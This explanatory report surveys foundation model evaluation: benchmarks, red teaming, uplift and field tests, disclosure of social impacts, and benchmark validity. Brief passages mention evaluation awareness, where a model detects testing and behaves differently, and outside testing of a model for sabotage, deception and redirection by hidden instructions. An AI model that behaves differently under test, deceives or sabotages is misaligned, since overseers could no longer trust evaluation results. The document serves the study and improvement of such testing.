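# Foundation model evaluations as evidence about societal impact and as a basis for release decisions

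## What foundation model evaluations are and what they are used for

Foundation model evaluation systematically assesses what a large, general-purpose AI model does, or the effects of its use. AI companies evaluate their own models, and government institutes, universities, journalists and hired testing firms evaluate them too. The results help to compare models, find dangers, describe how a model affects people and decide whether to release it to the public.

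Foundation model evaluation is a young practice, and its terms are not yet settled. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute for data and AI policy, interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024). Some used "evaluation" only for tests of the model itself, while others included studies of a model in use and of its effects on users or society. The institute adopted the wider meaning. Most interviewees also distinguished evaluations from audits, in which an auditor may examine how a company develops and governs its models as well as the models themselves.

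### Models and systems

A foundation model learns patterns from a very large and varied body of text, images or other data, and can then do many tasks. Developers first pre-train it on billions or trillions of examples, then refine its behaviour in post-training, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Hundreds of applications may depend on the same model.

Most people use a model only as part of a system, which is the model together with its interface, instructions, tools, filters and setting of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other software.

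The difference matters to a tester because the added parts change the output. A filter can stop a dangerous request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and a search tool can supply a fact that the model lacks. If one team tests the bare model and another tests the finished product, they may report different results without either making a mistake. Results also become outdated when the model changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that even small changes, such as a customer training the model further on specialised data (fine-tuning), can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features.

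### Benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and field tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The BBQ benchmark, for example, includes a story in which a man and a woman are late for a board meeting. Evaluators ask the model which of them was the secretary and compare the probabilities it gives to "man" and "woman". Benchmarks are popular because a computer can often run them unattended and because giving every model the same questions makes comparison easy. But benchmarks are narrow, so a good result on BBQ does not guarantee that a model is free of bias.

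Red teaming is a search by people or software for inputs that make a model fail or cause harm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the definition in a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and dates OpenAI's use of outside red teamers to the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public exercise in autumn 2024 in which participants tried, among other things, to make a meal-planning system give harmful food advice. Red teamers can change tactics as they go, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Their findings show that a failure is possible but do not measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

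An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. In one such study, which Bengio and colleagues cite, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools in that experiment are now at least a year old. The comparison group determines what an uplift study measures. In a study of whether a model helps people plan an attack with a biological weapon, the comparison group usually has internet access, so the difference between the groups is what the model adds to a web search.

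A field test examines a system in ordinary use. For example, researchers record what happens when people plan their meals with the meal planner. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines field testing, to see how people engage with a system in regular use, with model testing, to confirm what the system can do, and red teaming, to put it under stress. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot's autumn 2024 exercise, in which five organisations submitted seven applications built around three scenarios, including the meal planner. The same kind of application could therefore be tested in all three ways. Annotators then reviewed the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

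### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's example, foundation models such as GPT-4 or Claude 3 could in theory produce discriminatory text, but a developer can train such a model to refuse almost every time, so that it still has the capability but its propensity is low.

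A model's capabilities depend on the tools and access it has. The institute uses Lee Sharkey and colleagues' distinction between what a system could do with any conceivable tools and access, what it could come to do with the tools it has, and what it can do now in its current setting. A chatbot without an email account can write a fraudulent message but cannot send it. With an account, it can do both, even though the model is the same.

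Capability and propensity call for different tests. When evaluators look for a dangerous capability, they generally want to know whether the model can do the thing at all, so they work hard to bring out its best performance with better prompts, extra tools or additional training. This is called elicitation. To estimate propensity, they need to use typical prompts in typical conditions and count how often the behaviour appears. A model's capability is weak evidence of its propensity, because a behaviour that experts elicit after days of work may almost never appear in daily use.

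Methods for measuring propensities are less developed than those for measuring capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a formal model. Capability researchers can use item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as the test-taker's ability increases relative to the task's difficulty. The paper extends this theory to propensities and tests it on four, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance, so predictions of performance based on capability alone can be wrong.

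### Three levels at which effects appear

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts evaluations by what they examine: the AI system and its outputs, a person's interaction with it, or the wider society, economy and environment around it. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers learned that checking each component separately does not show whether a complex system of people and machines is safe. The paper uses misinformation as its running example.

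Model-level evaluation tests a model's outputs without real users or a real setting. To find false statements, evaluators can check a model's answers against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or run a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it has learned from human writing. These tests cannot settle whether anyone comes to harm, because content can be false without misleading people, or misleading without being fabricated. Hardly anyone is fooled by a fabricated video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph can mislead many people if someone attaches a false claim to it.

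Evaluations of interaction test whether people believe the statement. Experimenters show people synthetic material and record whether they can tell it from real material, or whether their opinions change. The results vary with what a person already believes, how much they trust the source and how the product presents the material. Remedies also need testing, because labelling some content as fake can make unlabelled content look more accurate than it is.

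At the level of society, researchers look at whether the falsehood spreads and how it affects public knowledge. In May 2023 an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened, and the US stock market briefly fell. A test of the image generator could have shown that it made convincing pictures of explosions, but not that newsrooms would run one. Researchers can measure how much false synthetic material appears in a representative sample of what people read and watch, or follow public trust in the media over time. Such effects take time and many users to appear, so, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, people can forecast them before release but measure them only afterwards.

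Evaluators can work on all three levels at once, and the levels overlap. Red teaming tests a model's outputs, but a record of how much difficulty the red teamers had is also evidence about interaction, because it indicates how hard it would be for a malicious user to get harmful outputs. Most existing evaluations assess outputs.

### Two jobs for the same tests

According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), engineers use evaluations to improve a model, buyers use them to choose one, operators and regulators use them to judge whether a model is ready for use, and researchers use them to study what models can do. Companies and governments now also want evaluations to provide evidence about a model's societal impact and a basis for deciding whether to release it.

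One use of foundation model evaluations is to describe societal impact, meaning the changes that a model's use causes in people's lives, groups and institutions, compared with what would have happened without it. This comparison is hard to make. If students write worse essays after a chatbot is introduced, an evaluator still has to find out how they would have written without it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) raises the prior question of who decides which aspects of human flourishing to evaluate. Capability benchmarks were not designed to answer questions about societal impact.

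The other use of evaluations is to inform decisions about whether to release a model, meaning to make it available to people outside the company that developed it. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations for this. Several developers have also set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger a safeguard or stop a release. In 2025 more than one company added safeguards to new models because it could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The decision matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them.

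These jobs fit together badly in time. A release decision comes before wide use, and the best evidence of societal impact comes after it.

Who does the testing also matters. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. A second-party evaluation is for someone with a commercial interest in the model, typically a customer considering buying it. Heads of organisations often have little else to rely on, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes them as making high-stakes choices without dependable evidence of what AI systems do in their own workplaces. Third-party evaluators are outside the developer-customer relationship and include regulators, academics, journalists and civil society groups. Their independence varies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's scheme also counts a consultancy hired by the developer as a third party, even though the developer writes its instructions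 and is the main reader of its findings.

Testing can start before a model exists, with checks of the training data and forecasts of likely effects. It can continue on intermediate versions during training, and developers usually do more testing before release, which the law now requires in some places. Post-release monitoring then gathers evidence on use, failures and harms.

### The evaluation gap

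Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to assess, for instance because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, good benchmark results alone do not predict how a system will behave with real users in real settings. Third, nobody can foresee every way a model will be used or fail, so testing before release always misses some.

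The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the same phrase for a different problem, the scarcity of evaluations that study users and society as well as the model. The problems are related because people who lack studies of real use rely on tests that predict it poorly. But a field could have enough of these studies and still predict real use poorly.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overestimate and underestimate progress at the same time, because a score reflects accidents of the test environment as well as the capability being tested. When test questions leak into the training data, scores rise even if the capability hasn't improved. Automated grading can miss the practical substance of a task. The paper proposes supplementing benchmarks by giving AI agents long, complicated tasks in the real world.

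### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model gives false answers to 3% of the questions on a factuality benchmark, and its developer is deciding whether to release it. Basing the decision on that result requires several inferences, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

The 3% has to reflect truthfulness rather than, for example, the model's familiarity with the questions. This requires construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named for. The rate also has to hold outside the test, when millions of people ask about their own illnesses and elections in their own words, which researchers call external validity. External validity is harder to establish if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently in the test.

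Evidence of how a model behaves in use is not enough to show how it affects its users, because a false answer does no harm if the reader dismisses it, and a correct one may do some if the reader misunderstands it. The model's effect on society also depends on whether errors spread or somebody corrects them, whether people stop checking facts elsewhere, and what they would have read if the model had not existed.

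In the last step, someone has to decide how many errors, and what harm from them, are acceptable in return for the model's benefits. This is a value judgment that measurement can't settle. The developer might release the model as it is, hold it back, add filters, or offer it first to a small group and see how they use it.

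## Which social impacts are evaluated, and by whom

Developers and regulators can consider a social impact in a release decision only if somebody has evaluated it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports that developers published with 186 models, as well as 248 sources that appeared after release. They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that build models. They found that developers publish little about most social impacts. Outside researchers publish more, but they lack access to some of the information they need.

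### Seven impacts and a scale from 0 to 3

The study covers seven impacts, taken from a classification by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. Three concern what a model produces: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, and disparate performance, which means that a model works worse for some groups of people than for others. In one example from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning when the questions were in a regional dialect. The fourth impact is privacy, because a model may repeat personal data from its training. The other three concern building and running a model: its environmental impact, its financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare the data and moderate content.

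The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each impact. A report with no evaluation of an impact got 0. A vague remark such as "We check for X" got 1, and a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on a named benchmark, got 2. A score of 3 required enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context. For environmental and financial costs, the researchers looked for details of hardware and resource use instead of benchmark results.

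The scale measures how thoroughly an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a badly designed bias test can score 3 if its report is thorough. Reuel and colleagues accept this limit and argue that nobody can judge an evaluation's quality until its details are public.

### Developers and outside evaluators

First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap appeared on all seven impacts in a statistical model that accounted for differences between developers, countries and regions. Depending on the impact, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times as high for third-party evaluations as for first-party ones.

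The study's breakdowns suggest that reports published at release averaged less than 0.77. The quarterly averages work out at about 0.56 for all 186 models, and the higher figure probably includes evaluations that developers published later. In the release reports, academic developers averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56 each, and government organisations 0.36.

Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers gathered their material. They scored the release report of every model they selected, so a developer that published nothing on bias got a 0. They found outside studies by searching for each impact by name, and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A thorough paper on bias alone could not average more than 0.43 across seven impacts, so the 2.64 almost certainly leaves out impacts a source did not address. It is good evidence that outside evaluators explain their tests well, but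 weaker evidence that they cover every impact of any particular model. Outside evaluators concentrate on popular models, mostly American and then Chinese, and they published almost nothing on moderation labour.

Average scores varied widely among the 16 developers sampled. Google had the highest at 1.30, well below 2, the score for a concrete result. Meta followed at 1.18 and Cohere at 1.0. OpenAI averaged 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32, while AI21 Labs and Z.ai tied for last at 0.29.

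Developers with different averages also had different strengths. Meta scored 2.75 on environmental cost and 0 on moderation labour. Anthropic scored 1.33 on sensitive content and 1.22 on bias, but 0 on both environmental cost and labour. BigScience, an open research collaboration, did best on disparate performance, with 2.33. Developers and outsiders reported sensitive content most consistently and neglected moderation labour most. Moderation labour came up in about 8% of first-party reports, or roughly 15 of the 186.

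### An uneven decline

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, especially on environmental impact and bias. The table shows the average scores of release reports in each quarter from spring 2022. No earlier quarter had more than four models.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q2 | 5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
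| 2022 Q3 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2022 Q4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| 2023 Q1 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 2023 Q2 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2023 Q4 | 11 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2024 Q1 | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 2024 Q2 | 15 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
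| 2024 Q4 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 2025 Q1 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2025 Q2 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The fall is clearest for environmental cost, where the average dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, with a partial recovery in late 2024. The study places the significant decrease after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already dropped to 0.50 by that quarter.

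Bias reporting has fluctuated much more. Its average fell to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, then rose to 1.09 a year later, the highest since early 2023. The average for all seven impacts more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025. But only 11 models came out in that last quarter, and a few detailed reports can shift the average of such a small group. The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter.

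Following one developer over time avoids the problem of the changing mix of developers. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed similar trends. The evidence that these companies reported less over time is therefore stronger than the evidence that bias reporting declined across the field.

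### Why developers leave impacts out

Reputation was prominent among the several reasons interviewees gave. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they do not want to look bad. Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Concern for reputation can also lead to more testing. Companies test intensively for toxic text because they worry it would embarrass them, whereas one interviewee thought that bias and unequal performance carried less reputational risk.

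Some impacts are also harder to measure than others. One interviewee said that sensitive content is easier to define, at least once the evaluator has chosen a cultural background, and called the other impacts nebulous. Reuel and colleagues blame a lack of reliable methods for the sparse evaluation of privacy and moderation labour. This can't be the whole explanation for privacy, since Google averaged 1.27 on it while nine of the 16 sampled developers averaged less than 0.2. It doesn't explain the gaps on environmental cost either, because several developers used to report that in some detail.

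Evaluations also take staff and money. A non-profit developer lacked the researchers to do them, and another interviewee said that designing a new evaluation framework takes a lot of time. In companies, these evaluations compete with other work. One interviewee said that they often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Ten interviews can show which motives exist but not how common they are. Small organisations and developers outside Europe and North America were poorly represented. Still, the motives fit the pattern of scores, especially the finding that developers report fairly often on sensitive content while many have stopped reporting environmental impact.

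### What outsiders cannot measure

Outside researchers with access to a model can study bias, sensitive content and disparate performance without much help from the developer. For example, they can ask the model the same question about men and women and compare the answers. They cannot find out by questioning the model how much electricity its training used, what the training cost, where the training data came from, or how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay. The developer has to disclose these facts, or at least enough underlying data to estimate them.

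Even a model's developer may not have all the information needed to calculate its environmental impact. The impact of a given amount of computing depends on where the data centre is, and many developers rent their computers. One interviewee complained that some providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". A developer in that position could still publish how much computing it used, which would let others calculate a range for the impact.

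More independent testing would thus improve the evidence on some impacts and hardly change it on others. Moderation labour is the clearest case, since developers rarely report it and outsiders have almost nothing to work from. (Outside evaluators also have trouble getting access to models, a separate obstacle to do with policy.)

### Effects that depend on use

Reuel and colleagues chose these seven impacts because a developer can examine each of them, at least roughly, before anyone uses the model. They left out effects that depend on how people use it, including changes in trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of authority. A developer could therefore score 3 on everything in the study without knowing whether its model had affected anyone. For example, a bias test may find that a model associates certain jobs with men, but a woman can be denied a job because of that association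 only after an employer uses the model.

Safety evaluators have paid little attention to such effects. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues found that safety evaluations mainly tested capabilities, and *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a similar imbalance. Most safety evaluations examine single answers to prompts that researchers have written. Those that involve people or longer conversations are usually red-teaming exercises, which are designed around a user who means harm. Neither kind resembles the conversations of a well-meaning person who talks to a chatbot every evening.

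Some outside researchers study harms to individual users. Stanford HAI describes an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of the companion app Replika. The harms they identified included verbal abuse, privacy violations and what they call relational transgression. According to Stanford HAI, most AI safety frameworks do not cover such relational harms.

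### Other surveys of disclosure

Reuel and colleagues stopped collecting reports in October 2025. Two other surveys cover roughly the same period and reach similar conclusions by different methods.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to use after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the 13 companies, as a group, disclosed little or nothing about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

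In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. Business customers may ask for this information before they buy, which would fit the interviewee's remark about product adoption.

For the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on several of the same capability benchmarks. Most results were missing for nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, including BBQ for bias and SimpleQA for factual accuracy. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these nine.

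A developer may have tested a model even where the cell is empty. Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal evaluations and red teaming but rarely publish results on shared benchmarks. A buyer therefore has no common score for comparing how biased two models are. Well-known independent platforms such as Epoch's Benchmarking Hub and Arena are not much help, because they mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images.

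### System cards in autumn 2026

A system card is a developer's description of a new system, its tests and its safeguards. Recent cards cover some impacts that lack their own category among the seven, especially effects on children and on users' mental health.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of how the model responds to users under 18. They cover self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and access to age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas. OpenAI also tested longer conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user responds to what the model says. Evaluators calculated the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's safety policies.

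Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks clinicians use models for, and its predecessor scored 60.5. OpenAI lowers the scores of long answers on this test because they have more chances to earn points. It also tested Astra for factual errors, using conversations in which people had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, and checked whether Astra repeated that mistake or made any others.

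These tests examine what Astra writes, and the people in the long conversations are simulated. OpenAI chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The results therefore support a comparison between two models, but a regulator cannot learn from them how many teenagers come to rely on Astra emotionally, or whether that number is rising. In the card's brief section on data and training, OpenAI says it filters its data, partly to reduce personal information, but gives no figures for energy, computing power or the labour of data workers.

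The cards still evaluate bias. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes evaluations of user wellbeing and of "bias and integrity", and describes the results of its standard safety tests as mixed compared with the previous model. The July card for Claude Opus 5 covered the same subjects and child safety, with results close to those of Opus 4.8. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on the November card for those models, lists in its contents a section on malicious influence campaigns, alongside sections on biological threats, cybersecurity and the safety of AI agents. Such campaigns concern society as well as individual users.

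Outside organisations also tested Astra, but on different subjects. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, looked for sabotage, deception and unauthorised attacks, and the security firm Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in other material could redirect the model. Reuel and colleagues had found the same division of labour a year earlier. They excluded reports that such testers had produced with developers because the reports dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. The independent studies of bias and unequal performance that they included had all appeared after release, too late to inform the original decision.

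## Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

A published evaluation is useful only if it measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English might rank the same pupils in the same order every year, but partly measure how well they read. The exam is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or swaps in similar questions. But it has poor construct validity, because its scores are weak evidence of mathematical ability.

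Researchers can check a test's reliability fairly directly by running it twice, or by splitting its questions into two halves and seeing whether both halves rank the models in the same order. Construct validity is harder to check because nobody has a true value for a model's bias or reasoning to compare the score with.

### From a concept to a score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate AI have the same problem as social scientists who measure ideology or democracy. It adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that separates four levels in measuring a concept such as stereotyping: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements.

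The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "stereotyping". Stereotyping can include insulting jokes, assumptions about who does which job, and descriptions that make all members of a group sound alike. People disagree about its limits, such as whether a generalisation that is true on average counts as a stereotype.

The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to something observable. An evaluator might define stereotyping as a tendency to assign a person the gender conventionally associated with their occupation when the text doesn't indicate their gender. This definition leaves out stereotypes about race, age and much else. Because it is written in ordinary language, people without technical training can object to it before anyone builds a test.

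The instruments are the questions, the instructions for human annotators, the scoring rule and the formula that combines the results. The measurements are the numbers that evaluators get when they apply these instruments to a model.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. Both define a stereotype in general terms but don't specify what to look for, so the online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports that the two benchmarks' results correlate only weakly on the same models. Rebalancing the data improved the agreement significantly, so part of the disagreement came from the mix of examples in each benchmark.

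The scoring rule can change what a test measures. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) put each question to a model ten times and calculated how far its choices departed from an even split. A model scores 1 if it picks the stereotypical answer all ten times, but also if it picks the opposite answer all ten times. A model that chooses at random scores about 0.25 on average, because ten random choices usually don't split evenly. The score therefore measures how concentrated the choices are, not how strong a stereotype is.

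Wallach and colleagues recommend several kinds of evidence for checking whether a test is valid. Evaluators can ask whether the test looks reasonable and whether it covers the important parts of the concept. People with disabilities might notice, for example, that a list of demeaning expressions omits calling them "inspirational". Evaluators can also check that scores agree with other tests of the same concept (convergent validity), differ from tests of other concepts (discriminant validity), fit what is already known, and predict related events outside the test. Finally, they should consider what happens when people use the scores. Validity depends on the purpose and the population, so a test that is valid in one setting needs checking again in another. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues add that evaluators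 should define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept.

### Two tests of stereotyping, two rankings

Two reasonable tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten tests of occupational gender bias and ran them on ten models. In Marked Personas, the model writes free descriptions of people. In WinoBias, it works out which person a pronoun refers to. In a hiring test, it must choose between two equally good candidates, with no neutral option. The table shows results for four of the models. Positive scores mean a model favours men or follows the stereotype, and negative scores mean it favours women.

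| Model | Marked Personas | WinoBias | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

If distance from zero measures bias, GPT-5.2 is the least biased of the four models on the first two tests and Mistral Large is the most biased. On the hiring test, Mistral Large is the least biased and GPT-5.2 is much more biased. The first result could matter to a publisher who uses a model to write stories, and the second to an employer who uses one to compare applicants.

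The disagreement goes beyond these four. Guey and colleagues compared how the eight tests that could separate the models ranked them. All eight detected bias, but their rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Random rankings would average 0.12. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues at IBM had also found, in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025), that widely used methods rank models differently.

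The rankings may have disagreed because of noise, since the tests were short (12 to 40 items each) and the leading models were similar. Guey and colleagues therefore added six older or smaller models. Some tests became more reliable (Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their rankings still did not agree. This suggests that the tests measure different things but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not run the two most reliable tests on the added models, and with so few models they could have missed a weak agreement.

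A model can also be left out of a ranking because it behaved well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question on the grounds that names alone were no basis for a decision. That was arguably the right response, but it left the model without a score, so the researchers had to drop it from the ranking.

### How common the faults are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest systematic review of benchmark validity. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

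Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the concept they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some of their questions from readily available data, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not carry over to harder numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

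These judgments are partly subjective. For the 46 papers that had two expert reviewers each, agreement between the reviewers was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

In a later audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 individual tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken test environments and faulty grading. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where about half of the faults concerned grading.

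Human experts checked 56 of the major faults the agent reported and fully agreed with 73%. If that rate held for the rest, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault that experts would confirm. The agent also misses some faults. On one coding benchmark, it fully identified 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. The experts' sample came from 12 benchmarks that developers use for new models, so the agent's accuracy on safety tests is less certain.

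### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing would score 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, it scored 41%, against 10% for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images, it scored 51% without the question or the image.

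These figures show that shortcuts exist, but not how much ordinary models use them. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) adds that a model may succeed by inferring the missing question and answering it, which takes real skill. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses this distinction to find bad questions. It gives models only the options and has them choose an answer and guess the question. If they choose the right answer but guess a different question, it marks the item as having a shortcut.

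Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, grades from this method agreed almost perfectly with a reliable automatic check (0.97 on a scale corrected for chance), while multiple-choice grades scored 0.26. Several models also ranked differently under the new format.

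Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, can happen even when developers act in good faith, because popular benchmarks circulate widely online. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for its stated purpose, but models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, so contamination has probably raised their GSM8K scores. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on its questions, by keeping whichever methods improve the score.

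SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, had both contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI stopped using it internally. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects behind the tasks. Some of the automatic checks also rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises the score and faulty grading of this kind lowers it, so nobody can tell from the total whether it is too high or too low. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their agent had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% and the ranking of models changed.

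### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models because their scores are too close together and too near the highest anyone has achieved. Akhtar and colleagues compared the best and fifth-best models on 60 language model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion.

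The figure of 29 depends on a statistical choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. A benchmark of 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100, which makes its scores look much less precise than they are. Using the actual number of questions hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but it moved 82% of them to a different one of the study's five saturation bands. Fewer than 29 would probably count as highly saturated under that calculation.

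Saturation can be a good sign if the models have mastered the task, but with bias this is hard to know. Guey and colleagues left BBQ out of their main ranking because the leading models almost always chose its neutral answer, yet the same models showed clear bias in other tests. The models may have learned to handle direct questions about stereotypes while still reproducing stereotypes in their other writing.

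### Wording, format and automated graders

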